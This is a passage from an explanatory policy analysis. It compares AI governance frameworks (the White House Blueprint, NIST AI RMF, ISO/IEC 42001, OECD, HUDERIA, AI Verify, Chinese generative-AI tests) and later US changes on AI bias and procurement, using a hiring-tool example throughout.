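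The last principle, *human alternatives, consideration, and fallback*, offers a much-criticised opt-out "where appropriate". The White House's companion document is firmer about appeals. A reviewer's decision should take effect throughout the system and undo the consequences of the original decision. Reviewers need training against *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's output too much. In one of the document's examples, a hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the mistake, her doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without pain relief. The evidence for this principle is mostly numerical: how many people asked for a review, what happened to their requests, and the average and longest waits.

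### Redesigning the ranking tool

At the launch, Nelson gave the example of a company whose hiring software screened out qualified women. She said the company could collect better data, redesign the algorithm or rethink its hiring process. The companion is more specific.

| Part of the tool | If the aim is only to rank | If the designer follows the companion |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Anything in the application | Attributes with a written reason, tested as proxies |
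| Model | The most accurate one | The one with the least adverse impact that does at least as well as recruiters |
| Old applications | Kept in case they are useful | Deleted on a timetable, with a new risk assessment before any new use |
| Applicant's screen | "Application received" | Notice of the software, its maker and its user, and how to reach a person |
| Rejection | Automatic below a cut-off | A person considers it, and the applicant can get an explanation |
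| After launch | The vendor fixes faults | The employer keeps testing for disparities |

The year of graduation is a good example of a proxy. It closely tracks age and adds little information about ability, so a designer would probably remove it. Years of experience also track age but may matter for the job, so the designer could keep them, limit their weight and monitor the effect. The office suggested storing demographic data separately from the data used for ranking, and in some cases testing only a sample, so that employers could still test for age disparities. An employer that did this would have the kind of data that the plaintiffs' expert in *Mobley* lacked.

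Which version of the tool to choose depends on how good the recruiters were. One repair to the tool in the earlier example raised the selection-rate ratio from 0.4 to 0.64 by selecting 12 more unqualified people from group B, which lowered the qualified share of everyone selected from 80% to 68% (56 people out of 82). If 65% of the recruiters' selections were qualified, both versions beat the recruiters, and the companion favours the repaired one. If the figure was 75%, the repaired version does worse than the recruiters. However, the office did not say which measure of performance to use, and the two versions perform equally if the measure is the number of qualified people selected.

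Human review could change the product more than anything else. In employment and other sensitive areas, the office wanted "human consideration for adverse or high-risk decisions", and a rejection is surely adverse. If the tool shortlists 50 of 2,000 applicants, somebody has to consider the other 1,950, which takes 65 hours at two minutes each. Employers buy the software largely to avoid such work. The companion's examples of high-risk decisions are criminal sentencing and medical care, so a designer could read the phrase more loosely and offer review only to applicants who appeal.

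The companion may also rule out LLMs for this job. For sensitive areas, the office wanted "fully-transparent models" that people can understand by examining them. A tool that adds up points for listed skills fits that description, but an LLM with billions of parameters does not. An LLM can write a reason for its ranking, but that reason may not match what produced the ranking, so it would not by itself count as a valid explanation. The office published the Blueprint eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, and the companion seems to have been written with simpler models in mind.

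The companion divides the work between vendor and employer more clearly than the OECD does. The organisation that uses the system is responsible for testing it after launch, so an employer could not rely only on the vendor's original results. The employer would still need the vendor's help to change the model or explain a score.

### The disclaimers

In its legal disclaimer, the office stated that the Blueprint is non-binding and is not US government policy. The Blueprint also does not change or interpret any law, or determine the American position in international negotiations. Agencies have a broad exception, since the office accepted that some or all of the principles may not suit a system that an agency uses for its mission.

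The White House's *Relationship to Existing Law and Policy* acknowledges that some of the protections were already law and others would have needed new laws. The office gave examples of existing law but no full list, so a designer cannot rely on the companion to tell which protections were already law.

The Blueprint's principles do not limit any lawful police or intelligence activity, and police may withhold or adjust notice to protect their sources and methods. Defence and national security agencies have their own ethical principles for AI, which the Blueprint can inform "where feasible".

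Withholding notice of surveillance has a sound reason, because suspects who know about it can avoid it. That reason does not apply to testing. A police force can check whether its facial recognition software makes more mistakes with Black faces without alerting any suspect, and the companion allows organisations to send reports to oversight bodies when they cannot publish them. The exception also covers some of the worst harms the office described, including wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches. The office answered that agencies remain subject to the courts, to existing privacy and civil liberties oversight, and to earlier policies such as a 2020 executive order on trustworthy AI in government.

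### Reception in October 2022

Supporters mostly praised the Blueprint as a beginning. The White House (2022) collected their statements two weeks after the launch and did not include critics. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, commended its examples of practical steps for companies and agencies. Consumer Reports, which tests products and campaigns for consumers, called the Blueprint "a critical first step" and asked Congress to turn the recommendations into law. Two software industry associations also welcomed it.

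EPIC, a privacy group that had worked with the office on its panel discussions, argued for the companion in particular by listing its specific actions. One was for developers to consult affected communities, document their concerns and reconsider the system in response. The list is a fair reply to anyone who has read only the principles, although many of the actions still depend on vague words such as "appropriate".

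The Axios article *White House's AI "Bill of Rights" enters crowded field* called the White House "late to this party", since IBM had issued AI principles in 2017, the European Union in 2019 and the Vatican in 2020. Officials told reporters they expected enforcement to come sector by sector, for example from the housing department if an algorithm discriminated in housing.

### The Chamber of Commerce's objection

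The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), a business lobby, complained about that plan. In August 2023 Tom Quaadman, who ran its technology centre, argued that agencies were implementing the Blueprint as policy even though the White House had explicitly called it a white paper and not policy, and that this put American companies at a disadvantage. He was also responding to calls for the White House to make the Blueprint mandatory.

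The Chamber had filed six freedom-of-information requests since the launch and complained that none had received an adequate answer. It now filed more with the science office and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, to find out whether officials were using the Blueprint to decide what to buy. Quaadman added that the science office had not adequately involved stakeholders, although the Chamber appears in the office's lists of respondents and meeting participants.

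The administration had given the Chamber some grounds for suspicion. At the launch, Nelson announced agency actions that would "begin to implement" the Blueprint, which is hard to reconcile with a disclaimer that it was not policy. As early as 2021, Lander and Nelson had suggested using federal purchasing power, and the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2022) promised new guidance on buying AI. According to the Federal News Network's *White House AI ‘Bill of Rights’ sets higher bar for agencies*, the health department was considering a rule that would give the Blueprint the force of law. In *The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, the lawyers Schildkraut, Kim and colleagues (2023) called the Blueprint "a clear indication" of the administration's regulatory goals.

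An agency can take an idea from a white paper without treating the paper as law. The health department still needs authority from a statute to propose a rule against discriminatory medical algorithms, and companies can comment on the draft and challenge the final rule in court. Some actions the White House announced with the Blueprint had begun before its release, including May 2022 guidance on hiring algorithms and disability.

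The Chamber had a stronger argument about purchasing. If a contracting officer rejected a product because it did not follow the Blueprint, the supplier would lose business over a text that had never gone through rulemaking. The Chamber's statement did not name a contract where this had happened, and the Chamber made its new requests to find out whether it had.

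## How do other official frameworks turn values into tasks?

The White House's companion to the Blueprint described what a good system should do. The AI RMF, which NIST published less than four months later, mostly sets out good practice for organisations and lets each one decide how good its systems have to be. Congress had ordered the framework in a 2020 statute, and NIST held three workshops and released two public drafts before publishing it. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes it as "voluntary, rights-preserving" and usable in any sector.

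### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) names seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Three are validity (the system does its job reliably), safety, and security (which includes recovering from attacks and faults). An engineer would want all three in a lift or a braking system too. The other four are accountability (which depends on transparency), explainability, privacy, and fairness (which includes controlling harmful bias). These four overlap considerably with the democratic values in the Blueprint and the OECD Recommendation. The list omits free expression and a right to contest decisions, although NIST includes appeals among its tasks.

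NIST treats validity as the foundation for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI. This makes sense for a tool that ranks applicants. If the tool cannot tell strong applicants from weak ones, as Castleman found of many language models, treating every group alike only makes its decisions equally bad for every group.

The framework distinguishes three kinds of bias, all of which can occur without prejudice. *Systemic* bias comes from institutions and society, for example when a tool learns from the records of a firm that mostly promoted men. *Computational and statistical* bias often comes from unrepresentative samples, such as training data with few applicants over 60. *Human-cognitive* bias affects how people read a system's output. For example, a recruiter may trust a score because its decimal point makes it look precise. NIST adds that a tool with balanced results can still be unfair,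 for instance if disabled people cannot use it.

The characteristics can conflict. When data is sparse, techniques that protect privacy can make a system less accurate, which affects fairness. Measurements can show how large a trade-off is, but NIST accepts that "they do not answer questions about how to navigate the tradeoff". It wants organisations to make that choice openly and be able to justify it.

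### Following harmful bias through the AI RMF

NIST groups the tasks under four functions. *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and training across the organisation. *Map* means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. *Measure* means testing the system before release and during use, and *Manage* means deciding what to do about the results. Under these headings, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sets out 72 short statements of what should be in place. An organisation may adopt some and skip others. NIST suggests ways to carry them out in an online Playbook, which is also voluntary.

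All four functions include tasks related to harmful bias. The table shows how an employer might carry out these tasks for the earlier example's ranking tool, which selected 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 20 of 100 from group B.

| Task | What NIST recommends | What the employer might record |
|---|---|---|
| Govern 1.2 | Make trustworthy AI part of company policy | A rule that no hiring tool goes live without a bias test |
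| Map 1.5 | Decide how much risk is tolerable | A selection-rate ratio of at least 0.8 |
| Map 5.1 | Estimate the likelihood and size of each impact | Complaints about similar tools, and the number of people who could lose an interview |
| Measure 2.11 | Evaluate fairness and bias | A ratio of 0.4, and a miss rate of 20% in both groups |
| Measure 3.3 | Let people report problems and appeal | How many applicants appealed, and how many succeeded |
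| Manage 1.1 | Decide whether to go ahead | A signed decision to delay the launch |
| Manage 1.3 | Plan a response to serious risks | A repair, with a deadline and a person in charge |
| Manage 1.4 | Document the risk that remains | A warning to recruiters that the ratio is still 0.64 |

Most of the technical work falls under Measure 2.11. NIST's *Measure*, a chapter of the Playbook, recommends that a team first identify the type of harm, since losing a job opportunity is different from reading a stereotype in a chatbot's answer. The team then identifies the groups at risk, including combinations such as older women. It quantifies the harm with a standard fairness metric, where one is suitable, and with metrics developed with the people affected. It also looks for proxies, such as credit scores and ZIP codes, and considers groups too small to show up in the averages. Finally, it sets an acceptable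 level of difference and decides what to do if the tool exceeds it.

NIST does not set that level, but refers organisations to their own policies, business requirements, ethical standards and the law. An employer that chose 0.8 would have to act on a ratio of 0.4, while one that chose 0.3 could record the same result as a pass, and both would have followed the framework. Discrimination law applies to both employers, and NIST's first task, Govern 1.1, is to understand and document legal requirements. However, the four-fifths rule is only a rule of thumb, so the law does not set a fixed number either.

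NIST lists four possible responses to a serious risk. The employer could mitigate it by repairing the tool, avoid it by not using the tool, transfer it, or accept it. The employer might transfer it through a contract that makes the vendor pay for any legal claims, which would protect the employer's finances but do nothing for the applicants in group B. Where no regulation or professional guideline sets a risk tolerance, NIST suggests that organisations plan using general business methods such as enterprise risk management.

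This work produces a file of evidence. Virginia ODGA's *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook*, written for state agencies, shows what such a file can contain: a bias assessment, fairness thresholds for judging vendors, monitoring procedures, and part of a *model card*, a standard summary of a model and its tests. NIST does not collect organisations' files or certify anyone. Besides the revision already under way, NIST plans a version of its *AI Risk Management Framework* for operators of critical infrastructure, according to the framework's web page.

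### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificates

An organisation that wants an outside check can use ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023. It is a management system standard, like ISO 9001 for quality. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess its risks, consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

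A certification firm then reads the documents, interviews staff and checks whether the organisation follows its own procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The AI RMF is free and has no official audit. ISO sells its standard, and the audits cost much more than the text, so certification is easier for large companies than for small ones.

The certificate covers the management process. The standard sets no maximum error rate or minimum selection-rate ratio, so a company could pass the audit with the tool that scored 0.4, as long as the company had assessed the disparity, put someone in charge of it and followed its own procedure for accepting it. Workday announced in 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. That is some evidence that the company manages AI risks systematically, but very little evidence about whether its software discriminated against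 the plaintiffs in *Mobley*.

Certifying a process still makes sense. A test result describes one version of a tool and one set of applicants, and it may soon be out of date because vendors update their models so often. A company with a working process should notice a new fault before an auditor does. But customers cannot tell from the certificate alone how strict the company was with itself, so they should also ask for its risk tolerances and latest test results. They should also check which products the certificate covers, because the company chooses them.

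### Weighing harms or ruling them out

The AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 both come from risk management, which banks, insurers and engineers practised long before AI. A manager estimates how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, and deals with the most serious risks first. NIST says the decision to use an AI system should also take into account "the relative risks, impacts, costs, and benefits".

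A rights approach starts from what each person is owed. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps", meaning roughly that someone should not lose a right merely because violating it would benefit others more. The EU's AI Act treats a few practices this way. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, however useful the information would be to them, except for medical or safety reasons.

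Suppose an employer uses automated video interview software that cannot understand 20 of its 2,000 applicants because they have a speech impairment. A risk manager might give this low priority, since it affects 1% of applicants and would be expensive to fix. Under a rights approach, those 20 people have lost a fair chance because of a disability, and the money saved on the other 1,980 interviews does not justify that. The employer has to interview them in some other way or stop using the software. American disability law mostly follows the rights approach, but it excuses an employer from an accommodation that would cause "undue hardship", so it still allows some weighing of the employer's burden against the applicant's rights.

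The rights side's best argument is that the employer decides how much risk to tolerate and receives the savings, while the applicants bear the harm. If total benefits decide the matter, an employer can justify almost anything done to a small enough group, and discrimination law is often meant to protect small groups. Risk estimates are also least reliable for new systems, so a precise-looking score may be little better than a guess.

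Defenders of risk management can respond that every way of hiring people harms someone, and that human recruiters also discriminate. If an employer rejects a tool because it sometimes violates a right, the applicants go back to recruiters who may violate it more often. Rights can also conflict, as privacy and equal treatment do when an employer needs applicants' ages to test for age discrimination. Someone with a limited budget has to set priorities, and it is better to do this in writing, where others can challenge the reasoning.

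The two approaches overlap. Many human rights are qualified, so a government may limit privacy if the limit is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and judging proportionality involves weighing. NIST recommends halting development when a system's risks are unacceptable, for example when it is already causing severe harm. A privacy group can also use the AI RMF. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* reads the Measure function as a call for companies to test regularly for fairness and consider civil liberties. The OECD combines the language of both approaches in one document, stating that AI actors should respect human rights and manage risks to them.

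Combining risk management with a rights approach works best when someone other than the company sets the limits. If the law rules out a result, risk management is a sensible way to find out whether a system is likely to produce it. Without such a limit, an organisation can follow the AI RMF and still accept a harm that a rights approach would forbid. The framework is intended to be "rights-preserving", but its 72 statements do not guarantee this.

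### Governments and companies that report on themselves

International bodies and other governments also use reporting, impact assessments and software tests to gather evidence of how values are put into practice. The OECD asks governments to report on how they follow its Recommendation and runs the Hiroshima reporting framework, in which companies describe their practices. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has an impact assessment method called HUDERIA. Singapore offers a software test kit, AI Verify.

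| | Who fills it in | Who checks it | What the public sees | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Recommendation | Governments | The OECD, in periodic reviews | A database of policies | 46 governments at the end of 2023 |
| Hiroshima framework | Companies and other organisations | The OECD analyses the answers but certifies nothing | The reports | 25 reports by May 2026 |
| HUDERIA | The organisation responsible for a system | Depends on national rules | Depends on national rules | No central register |
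| AI Verify | The company that owns the system | Nobody, unless it hires a tester | Whatever the company releases | No count of users; 17 organisations in a 2025 testing pilot |

The Recommendation began with a group of more than 50 experts, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The OECD adopted the text in May 2019. A month later the leaders of the G20, which includes China and Russia, welcomed principles drawn from it. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in 2023 and revised the rest in May 2024. It changed the heading "human-centred values and fairness" to one that names the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. It also added passages on misinformation and misuse, and on being able to override, repair or retire a system safely.

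Twice a year, the OECD invites a contact in each participating country to report new AI policies. By January 2024 it had recorded 1,020 initiatives in 70 jurisdictions, and 41 of the 46 governments that adhere to the Recommendation had a national AI strategy. In its five-year review, the OECD (2024) concluded that these governments were implementing the Recommendation.

The evidence for that conclusion is mainly about policies. A strategy that promises fairness counts as an initiative whether or not any system becomes fairer, and many governments would probably have written strategies without the OECD. According to the same review, few countries had set up ways to monitor and evaluate their strategies. The OECD's influence is clearest in definitions, since the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention both adopted its updated definition of an AI system. The next review is due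 by 2029.

The Hiroshima framework began during Japan's 2023 G7 presidency, when the seven governments agreed on a code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The G7 later asked the OECD for a way to monitor voluntary use of the code, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The reporting framework opened in February 2025. The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* lists transparency, peer learning and aligning AI development with democratic values among its aims.

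An organisation answers questions such as how it identifies risks, protects its systems and authenticates content, and the OECD publishes the answers. CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* points out that a listing is not an endorsement or certification. Readers are supposed to provide the check by comparing companies, which works only if the answers are specific. A competitor or journalist can question a reported ratio of 0.64, but a report of regular bias testing gives them nothing to question.

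Participation grew slowly at first. OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* announced reports from 19 organisations in the first batch, and the total had reached only 25 by 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*. Later that month the OECD launched a simpler version, with separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or use them. The OECD (2026) reported that more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Paris transport operator RATP. The OECD has since begun to analyse submissions, first in *Inside AI risk management* and then in *Governing agentic AI*, a post on AI agents. Organisations that volunteer are probably more careful than average, so even good reports would not show how the rest of the industry behaves.

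### HUDERIA, an impact assessment based on rights

In November 2024, the Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted HUDERIA, guidance for assessing AI's risks and impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's AI convention requires countries that join it to have such risks assessed but does not prescribe a method. HUDERIA is non-binding, and countries can adapt it or use another method.

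The organisation responsible for a system first studies the setting, design and planned use, and considers whether AI is suitable at all. It consults people the system may affect. For each right at risk, it then judges how serious and how probable the harm would be, how many people would suffer it, and whether it would be reversible. Finally, it plans how to deal with the harms, giving priority to avoiding them, then to reducing them, and lastly to compensating for them. It repeats the assessment as the system changes.

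In the video interview example, few people are affected, but the harm to each is serious and hard to reverse once the employer has filled the job. The organisation has to judge seriousness and reversibility separately from numbers, so the harm to the 20 applicants is less likely to be hidden by an average. HUDERIA therefore applies risk management techniques to rights. It does not fully settle the dispute between the two approaches, because the organisation still has to judge whether the remaining harm is acceptable.

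HUDERIA also covers harm to democratic institutions, such as when an AI system distorts public debate before an election. Such harm is hard to find by testing a system on one person at a time, and the AI RMF barely covers it.

The main weakness is that outsiders may never see the result. Each country decides whether anyone must review or publish an assessment. There is no central register, so nobody can count how many organisations have used the method or find out whether any dropped a system because of it.

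### AI Verify, a software test kit

Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, introduced AI Verify as a pilot in May 2022 and made the software open source in June 2023. AI Verify combines process checks with technical tests. For the process checks, a company answers questions about 11 principles, including fairness, accountability and human oversight, and supplies documents as evidence. The technical tests cover fairness, explainability and robustness. The software runs on the company's own computers, so the company does not have to hand over its model or data.

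To test a ranking tool with AI Verify, an engineer loads the model and a set of past applications and marks the sensitive attribute, such as sex. A series of questions helps the engineer choose a fairness measure, such as equal miss rates. The software then calculates and reports the gap between the groups. Of these mechanisms, AI Verify is the closest to a design requirement, because another engineer with the same model and data could repeat the calculation.

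But IMDA does not set ethical standards through the kit, and it warns that a tested system may still be biased or unsafe. The company chooses the measure and the data, decides whether the gap is acceptable, and does not have to show anyone the report.

AI Verify's original technical tests worked on models that sort cases into categories or predict numbers, but not on LLMs. Singapore released a separate kit for LLMs, Project Moonshot, in 2024. In 2025 it ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, which provided the outside check that AI Verify does not require. IMDA and NIST have also published a table that matches AI Verify to the AI RMF, so a company can use the same evidence for both.

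### China's "core socialist values"

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to follow interim measures issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies. Their services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not, for example, incite people to overthrow the socialist system or undermine national unity. The same article of the measures requires companies to prevent discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief, sex, age and health.

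China's official list of 12 core socialist values includes patriotism and harmony, but also democracy, freedom, equality and the rule of law. The words alone do not distinguish it from the OECD's list. The main difference is who interprets them. In China the Communist Party does, and citizens cannot overrule its interpretation through competitive elections or independent courts.

China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, turns values into tasks by a method that would be familiar to anyone who has worked with the AI RMF or AI Verify. In February 2024 it published a list of 31 risks, eight of which concern core socialist values and nine discrimination. A company must write at least 2,000 test questions. People then check the model's answers to a sample of at least 1,000, and at least 90% must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not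 answer. But it may refuse no more than 5% of a set of legitimate questions on subjects such as Chinese history and culture, so that companies cannot pass by making it refuse everything.

In van de Poel's terms, Chinese officials have turned a value into a design requirement. They set numerical thresholds, which the White House and NIST did not attempt, although someone still has to decide whether a particular answer undermines national unity. This precision makes compliance easier to test, but it does not make the rules more democratic and can make censorship more thorough.

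A company whose service could influence public opinion must submit its assessment to the authorities, who can run their own tests before they register the service. The authorities had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, and they publish the names of the services but not the test results. A national standard based on the committee's requirements took effect in November 2025. It is officially only recommended, but companies follow it because they need the registration to offer such a service to the public.

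## What happens when a new government wants different values?

China's requirements show that officials can turn very different values into tasks. In the United States, the official values changed when the government did. President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, on his first day back in office. He did not need to repeal the Blueprint because it was not binding. His administration then turned to the guidance and purchasing rules that companies, schools and agencies still used.

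### The instruction to NIST

On 23 July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, a list of more than 90 actions for federal agencies. One was for NIST to revise its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) by removing references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and to climate change. DEI is a broad name for policies meant to help groups that institutions have excluded or treated badly. The framework's online edition now carries a notice about the planned changes. The White House wanted the AI that the government buys to reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

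NIST had apparently not released the revision by early December 2026. In late August, thirteen months after the instruction, it still described a new version as "in progress". Its bulletin of 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers other work that the Action Plan prompted but does not mention a new framework.

Under the heading Govern 3, NIST asks organisations to give priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" when they manage AI risks, and this passage is an obvious candidate for deletion. The instruction is harder to apply elsewhere. The framework's summary calls for technology that is "equitable and accountable" and mentions risks to the planet, but does not use the phrase "climate change". An editor who searched for the banned terms would keep those sentences, while one who looked for the ideas behind the terms might cut both. More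 of NIST's 2024 companion on generative AI could be cut, because it discusses false information and environmental harm at length, but the Action Plan names only the main framework.

A narrow edit would leave Measure 2.11 in place, so NIST would still recommend that organisations test their systems for bias. Losing Govern 3 could matter before testing begins, because a team that includes someone with a speech impairment is more likely to ask whether interview software can understand applicants who have one.

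### Buying rules for neutral models

President Trump also signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July. It sets out two Unbiased AI Principles for LLMs that agencies buy. *Truth-seeking* requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. *Ideological neutrality* requires a model to be a nonpartisan tool that does not slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas".

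The second sentence of the neutrality principle is narrower than the first. It bars developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan or ideological judgements, unless the user asks for them or can easily find them. A company whose model leans to one side by accident could argue that it has complied, and so could a company that openly publishes a slanted system prompt.

OMB turned the principles into purchasing rules in December 2025 with memo M-26-04, which runs for two years. For every LLM, OMB tells agencies to request at least four things from the vendor:

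- an acceptable use policy, which describes appropriate and inappropriate uses of the product
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, known risks and test scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials or a developer guide
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be as simple as an email inbox.

Large AI companies already publish most of this. None of the four items requires measuring political bias, so a vendor could supply them all without knowing which way its model leans.

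An agency that wants more assurance, for example because the public will use the model, can ask for *enhanced* disclosure. This covers the points at which values enter an LLM (including training, system prompts and filters), the methods and results of the vendor's own bias tests, and any changes a reseller made to the model. Vendors may also have to disclose training done abroad and changes made to comply with the rules of any government other than the federal one, which includes state rules (Kraus, 2025, *OMB Releases Guidance on Trump's 'Woke AI' Executive Order*).

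The contract terms applied to new purchases at once, although agencies had until March 2026 to update their policies. Agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend one. The contract should make the disclosures a condition of payment. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract for default, and under the executive order the vendor pays the cost of removing the system. OMB exempted national security systems but encouraged agencies to follow the memo for those as well. It also exempted free open-source models, for which agencies need only make their own checks.

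David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the order was aimed mainly at DEI. But according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), the memo reads more like the government's usual approach to high-risk contracts, and the word "woke" appears only in the title of the order. OMB left each agency to decide what counts as a neutral answer.

### The Energy Department's version

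On 8 May 2026, two months after the deadline, the Energy Department told its contracting officers in a letter how to apply OMB's memo. It attached a contract clause for them to use, which requires that an AI system not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" in its default behaviour. This part of the definition covers accidental leanings as well as intended ones. In van de Poel's terms, the department chose a stricter norm for the same value.

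| | OMB's minimum | OMB's enhanced tier | Energy Department's clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Not required | If the agency asks | If the department asks |
| Tests for political bias | Not required | Vendor's results, if the agency asks | Contractor must test and supply a summary on request |
| Repeat checks | Not required | No fixed interval | Normally every year |
| Pass mark | None | None | None |

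The contractor must look for ideological, demographic and viewpoint bias, using pairs of matched prompts where feasible. It is unclear who writes the tests, because the clause refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". A contractor that fails to comply gets a written notice and a period to correct the problem at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure for future contract decisions, or terminate the contract. The clause also applies to subcontractors.

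Without a pass mark, a contracting officer has to judge whether a model's lean is "material". This is difficult because the clause covers "any viewpoint". A model that tells users the Earth is round disfavours the view that it is flat, and the clause's other principle, truth-seeking, requires it to do so.

In the letter, the Energy Department adds the new values but keeps much of the older approach. Before buying an AI system, officials must assess its effects on civil rights and privacy, and suppliers must submit a plan for finding and reducing bias. The department also requires systems to comply with guidance from the AI RMF, the framework that NIST has to revise.

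The letter excludes management and operating contracts, under which outside organisations run most of the department's national laboratories. The department said it excluded them because applying the policy to research is complex, and it promised further guidance.

### The withdrawn guidance for schools

The Education Department went further and withdrew a document on AI discrimination. Klein (2026), in *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools*, reported on 3 December 2026 that it was one of more than 100 guidance documents the administration had scrapped. Modan (2026), in *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents*, gave the exact number as 118. The department called them "outdated, inconsistent, or unnecessary" and said withdrawing them would reduce "federal micromanagement" of schools.

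The Department of Education's civil rights office had issued the AI document, *Avoiding the Discriminatory Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in November 2024. It was the office's first on the subject and contained 21 examples of possible discrimination, K-12 Dive reported. The document told schools that it had no legal force and created no new standards. It was meant to show how existing civil rights law applied to AI and which complaints would probably lead to an investigation.

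In one example, a teacher runs book reports through a program meant to detect AI-written text. The program makes few mistakes with native English speakers but many with other pupils. It flags the only two pupils who are still learning English, and the teacher fails them, though both wrote their own reports. A parent appeals, but the principal accepts the program's result.

In another example, a school decides punishments using a program's predictions of which pupils will commit serious offences. The program isn't given pupils' race, but it learned from the records of a school that had punished Black pupils more often and more harshly than other comparable pupils. When parents complain, the principal tells them that a machine that isn't given race must be less biased than a person.

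The withdrawal does not make either practice legal. Congress's ban on race discrimination in federally funded schools still applies, and parents can still complain. But principals no longer have an official explanation of why leaving race out of the inputs is not enough, and parents have less to cite in a complaint.

A change to the regulations in July 2026 probably matters more. The Education Department will no longer treat a school policy as discriminatory for disproportionately harming one group unless the school intended the harm, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). Lawyers call this unintended harm *disparate impact*. The Department of Education (2026) traced the change to the April 2025 executive order, which made it federal policy to eliminate liability for disparate impact "in all contexts". In December 2025, the Justice Department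 had removed this liability from its own regulations under the same statute.

The withdrawn document analysed the punishment program as different treatment of similar pupils, which remains illegal. The parents would struggle to prove this, because nobody at the school told the program to mark down Black pupils and the principal sincerely thinks it is fair. They might argue that the school became responsible when it did nothing after they pointed out the pattern, but under the old regulation the pattern itself could have supported a case.

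### Did one ideology replace another?

The administration argues that earlier policies had already made AI ideological. The executive order, as quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk, claims that DEI leads to "the suppression or distortion of factual information" about race or sex. Its best-known example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. This happened with Google's Gemini model. In February 2024, Google stopped the model from generating pictures of people and admitted that its efforts to show a range of people had gone wrong.

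Gao and colleagues' hiring experiments offer some further support, since seven of the thirteen newer models favoured Black names. Companies that train a model to avoid one bias can evidently end up with the opposite one. But neither case shows that government guidance was responsible. Under the Blueprint, systems should not discriminate by race, but those seven models did, and Google made its own decisions about Gemini.

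The administration makes a separate argument about disparate impact. Education Department spokesperson Sabin Sidney said the Obama and Biden administrations had used the concept to pressure schools into disciplining pupils "differently based on race" so that the totals would look fair. Ma (2026), in *Trump administration moves to limit fixes for systemic racism in schools*, reports both this argument and critics' fear that the changes will make it easier to get away with discrimination.

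The administration and its critics both say they want equal treatment, but they disagree about what that means for the earlier hiring tool, with its selection-rate ratio of 0.4. The administration holds that an employer that adjusts the tool to raise the ratio treats people differently because of their group. Its critics worry that leaving the tool unchanged may exclude people for reasons unrelated to the job. This concern is especially important with AI, because a system that learns from past decisions can discriminate without anyone intending it. The administration is right that a low ratio does not prove discrimination, but employers could already defend a low ratio by showing that the procedure was related to the job.

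Critics also say the new rules impose an ideology of their own. The executive order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it associates with DEI. Social scientists study both, and a model that accurately summarises their research could look ideological to an official who has read the order. OMB did not repeat the list in its memo, which reduces the risk, but a cautious supplier will read the order as well as the memo.

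The other complaint is that the government applies its principles selectively. Hickok wrote that the administration seems to accept certain biases. Groups including one that Hickok belongs to warned OMB that buying xAI's model Grok would violate the order. Grok had praised Hitler in public posts in July 2025. The Defense Department announced a contract with xAI the following week, and in September the government's purchasing agency offered Grok to all federal agencies. One episode does not establish how a model usually behaves, and xAI apologised and changed Grok's instructions. Still, the government bought Grok despite these posts, even though it used Google's mistake with historical images as an example in an executive order.

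### How a paired test works

Officials would not have to rely on such episodes if they could measure neutrality. The usual method is the *paired prompt*, which OMB gives as an example of a bias test. The tester sends a model two requests that differ only in their political side, then compares the responses. One request might ask for a short essay arguing that voters should have to show photo identification, and the other for a short essay arguing that they should not. A model that writes three confident paragraphs for one side and one paragraph full of warnings for the other has treated the two users differently. Gao and colleagues used the same design when they changed only an applicant's name.

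One pair is weak evidence because a model's answers vary between attempts. Suppose a tester sends 100 pairs to each of two models and asks a judge which essay in each pair is better.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 90 | 90 |
| Better for the liberal side | 5 | 10 |
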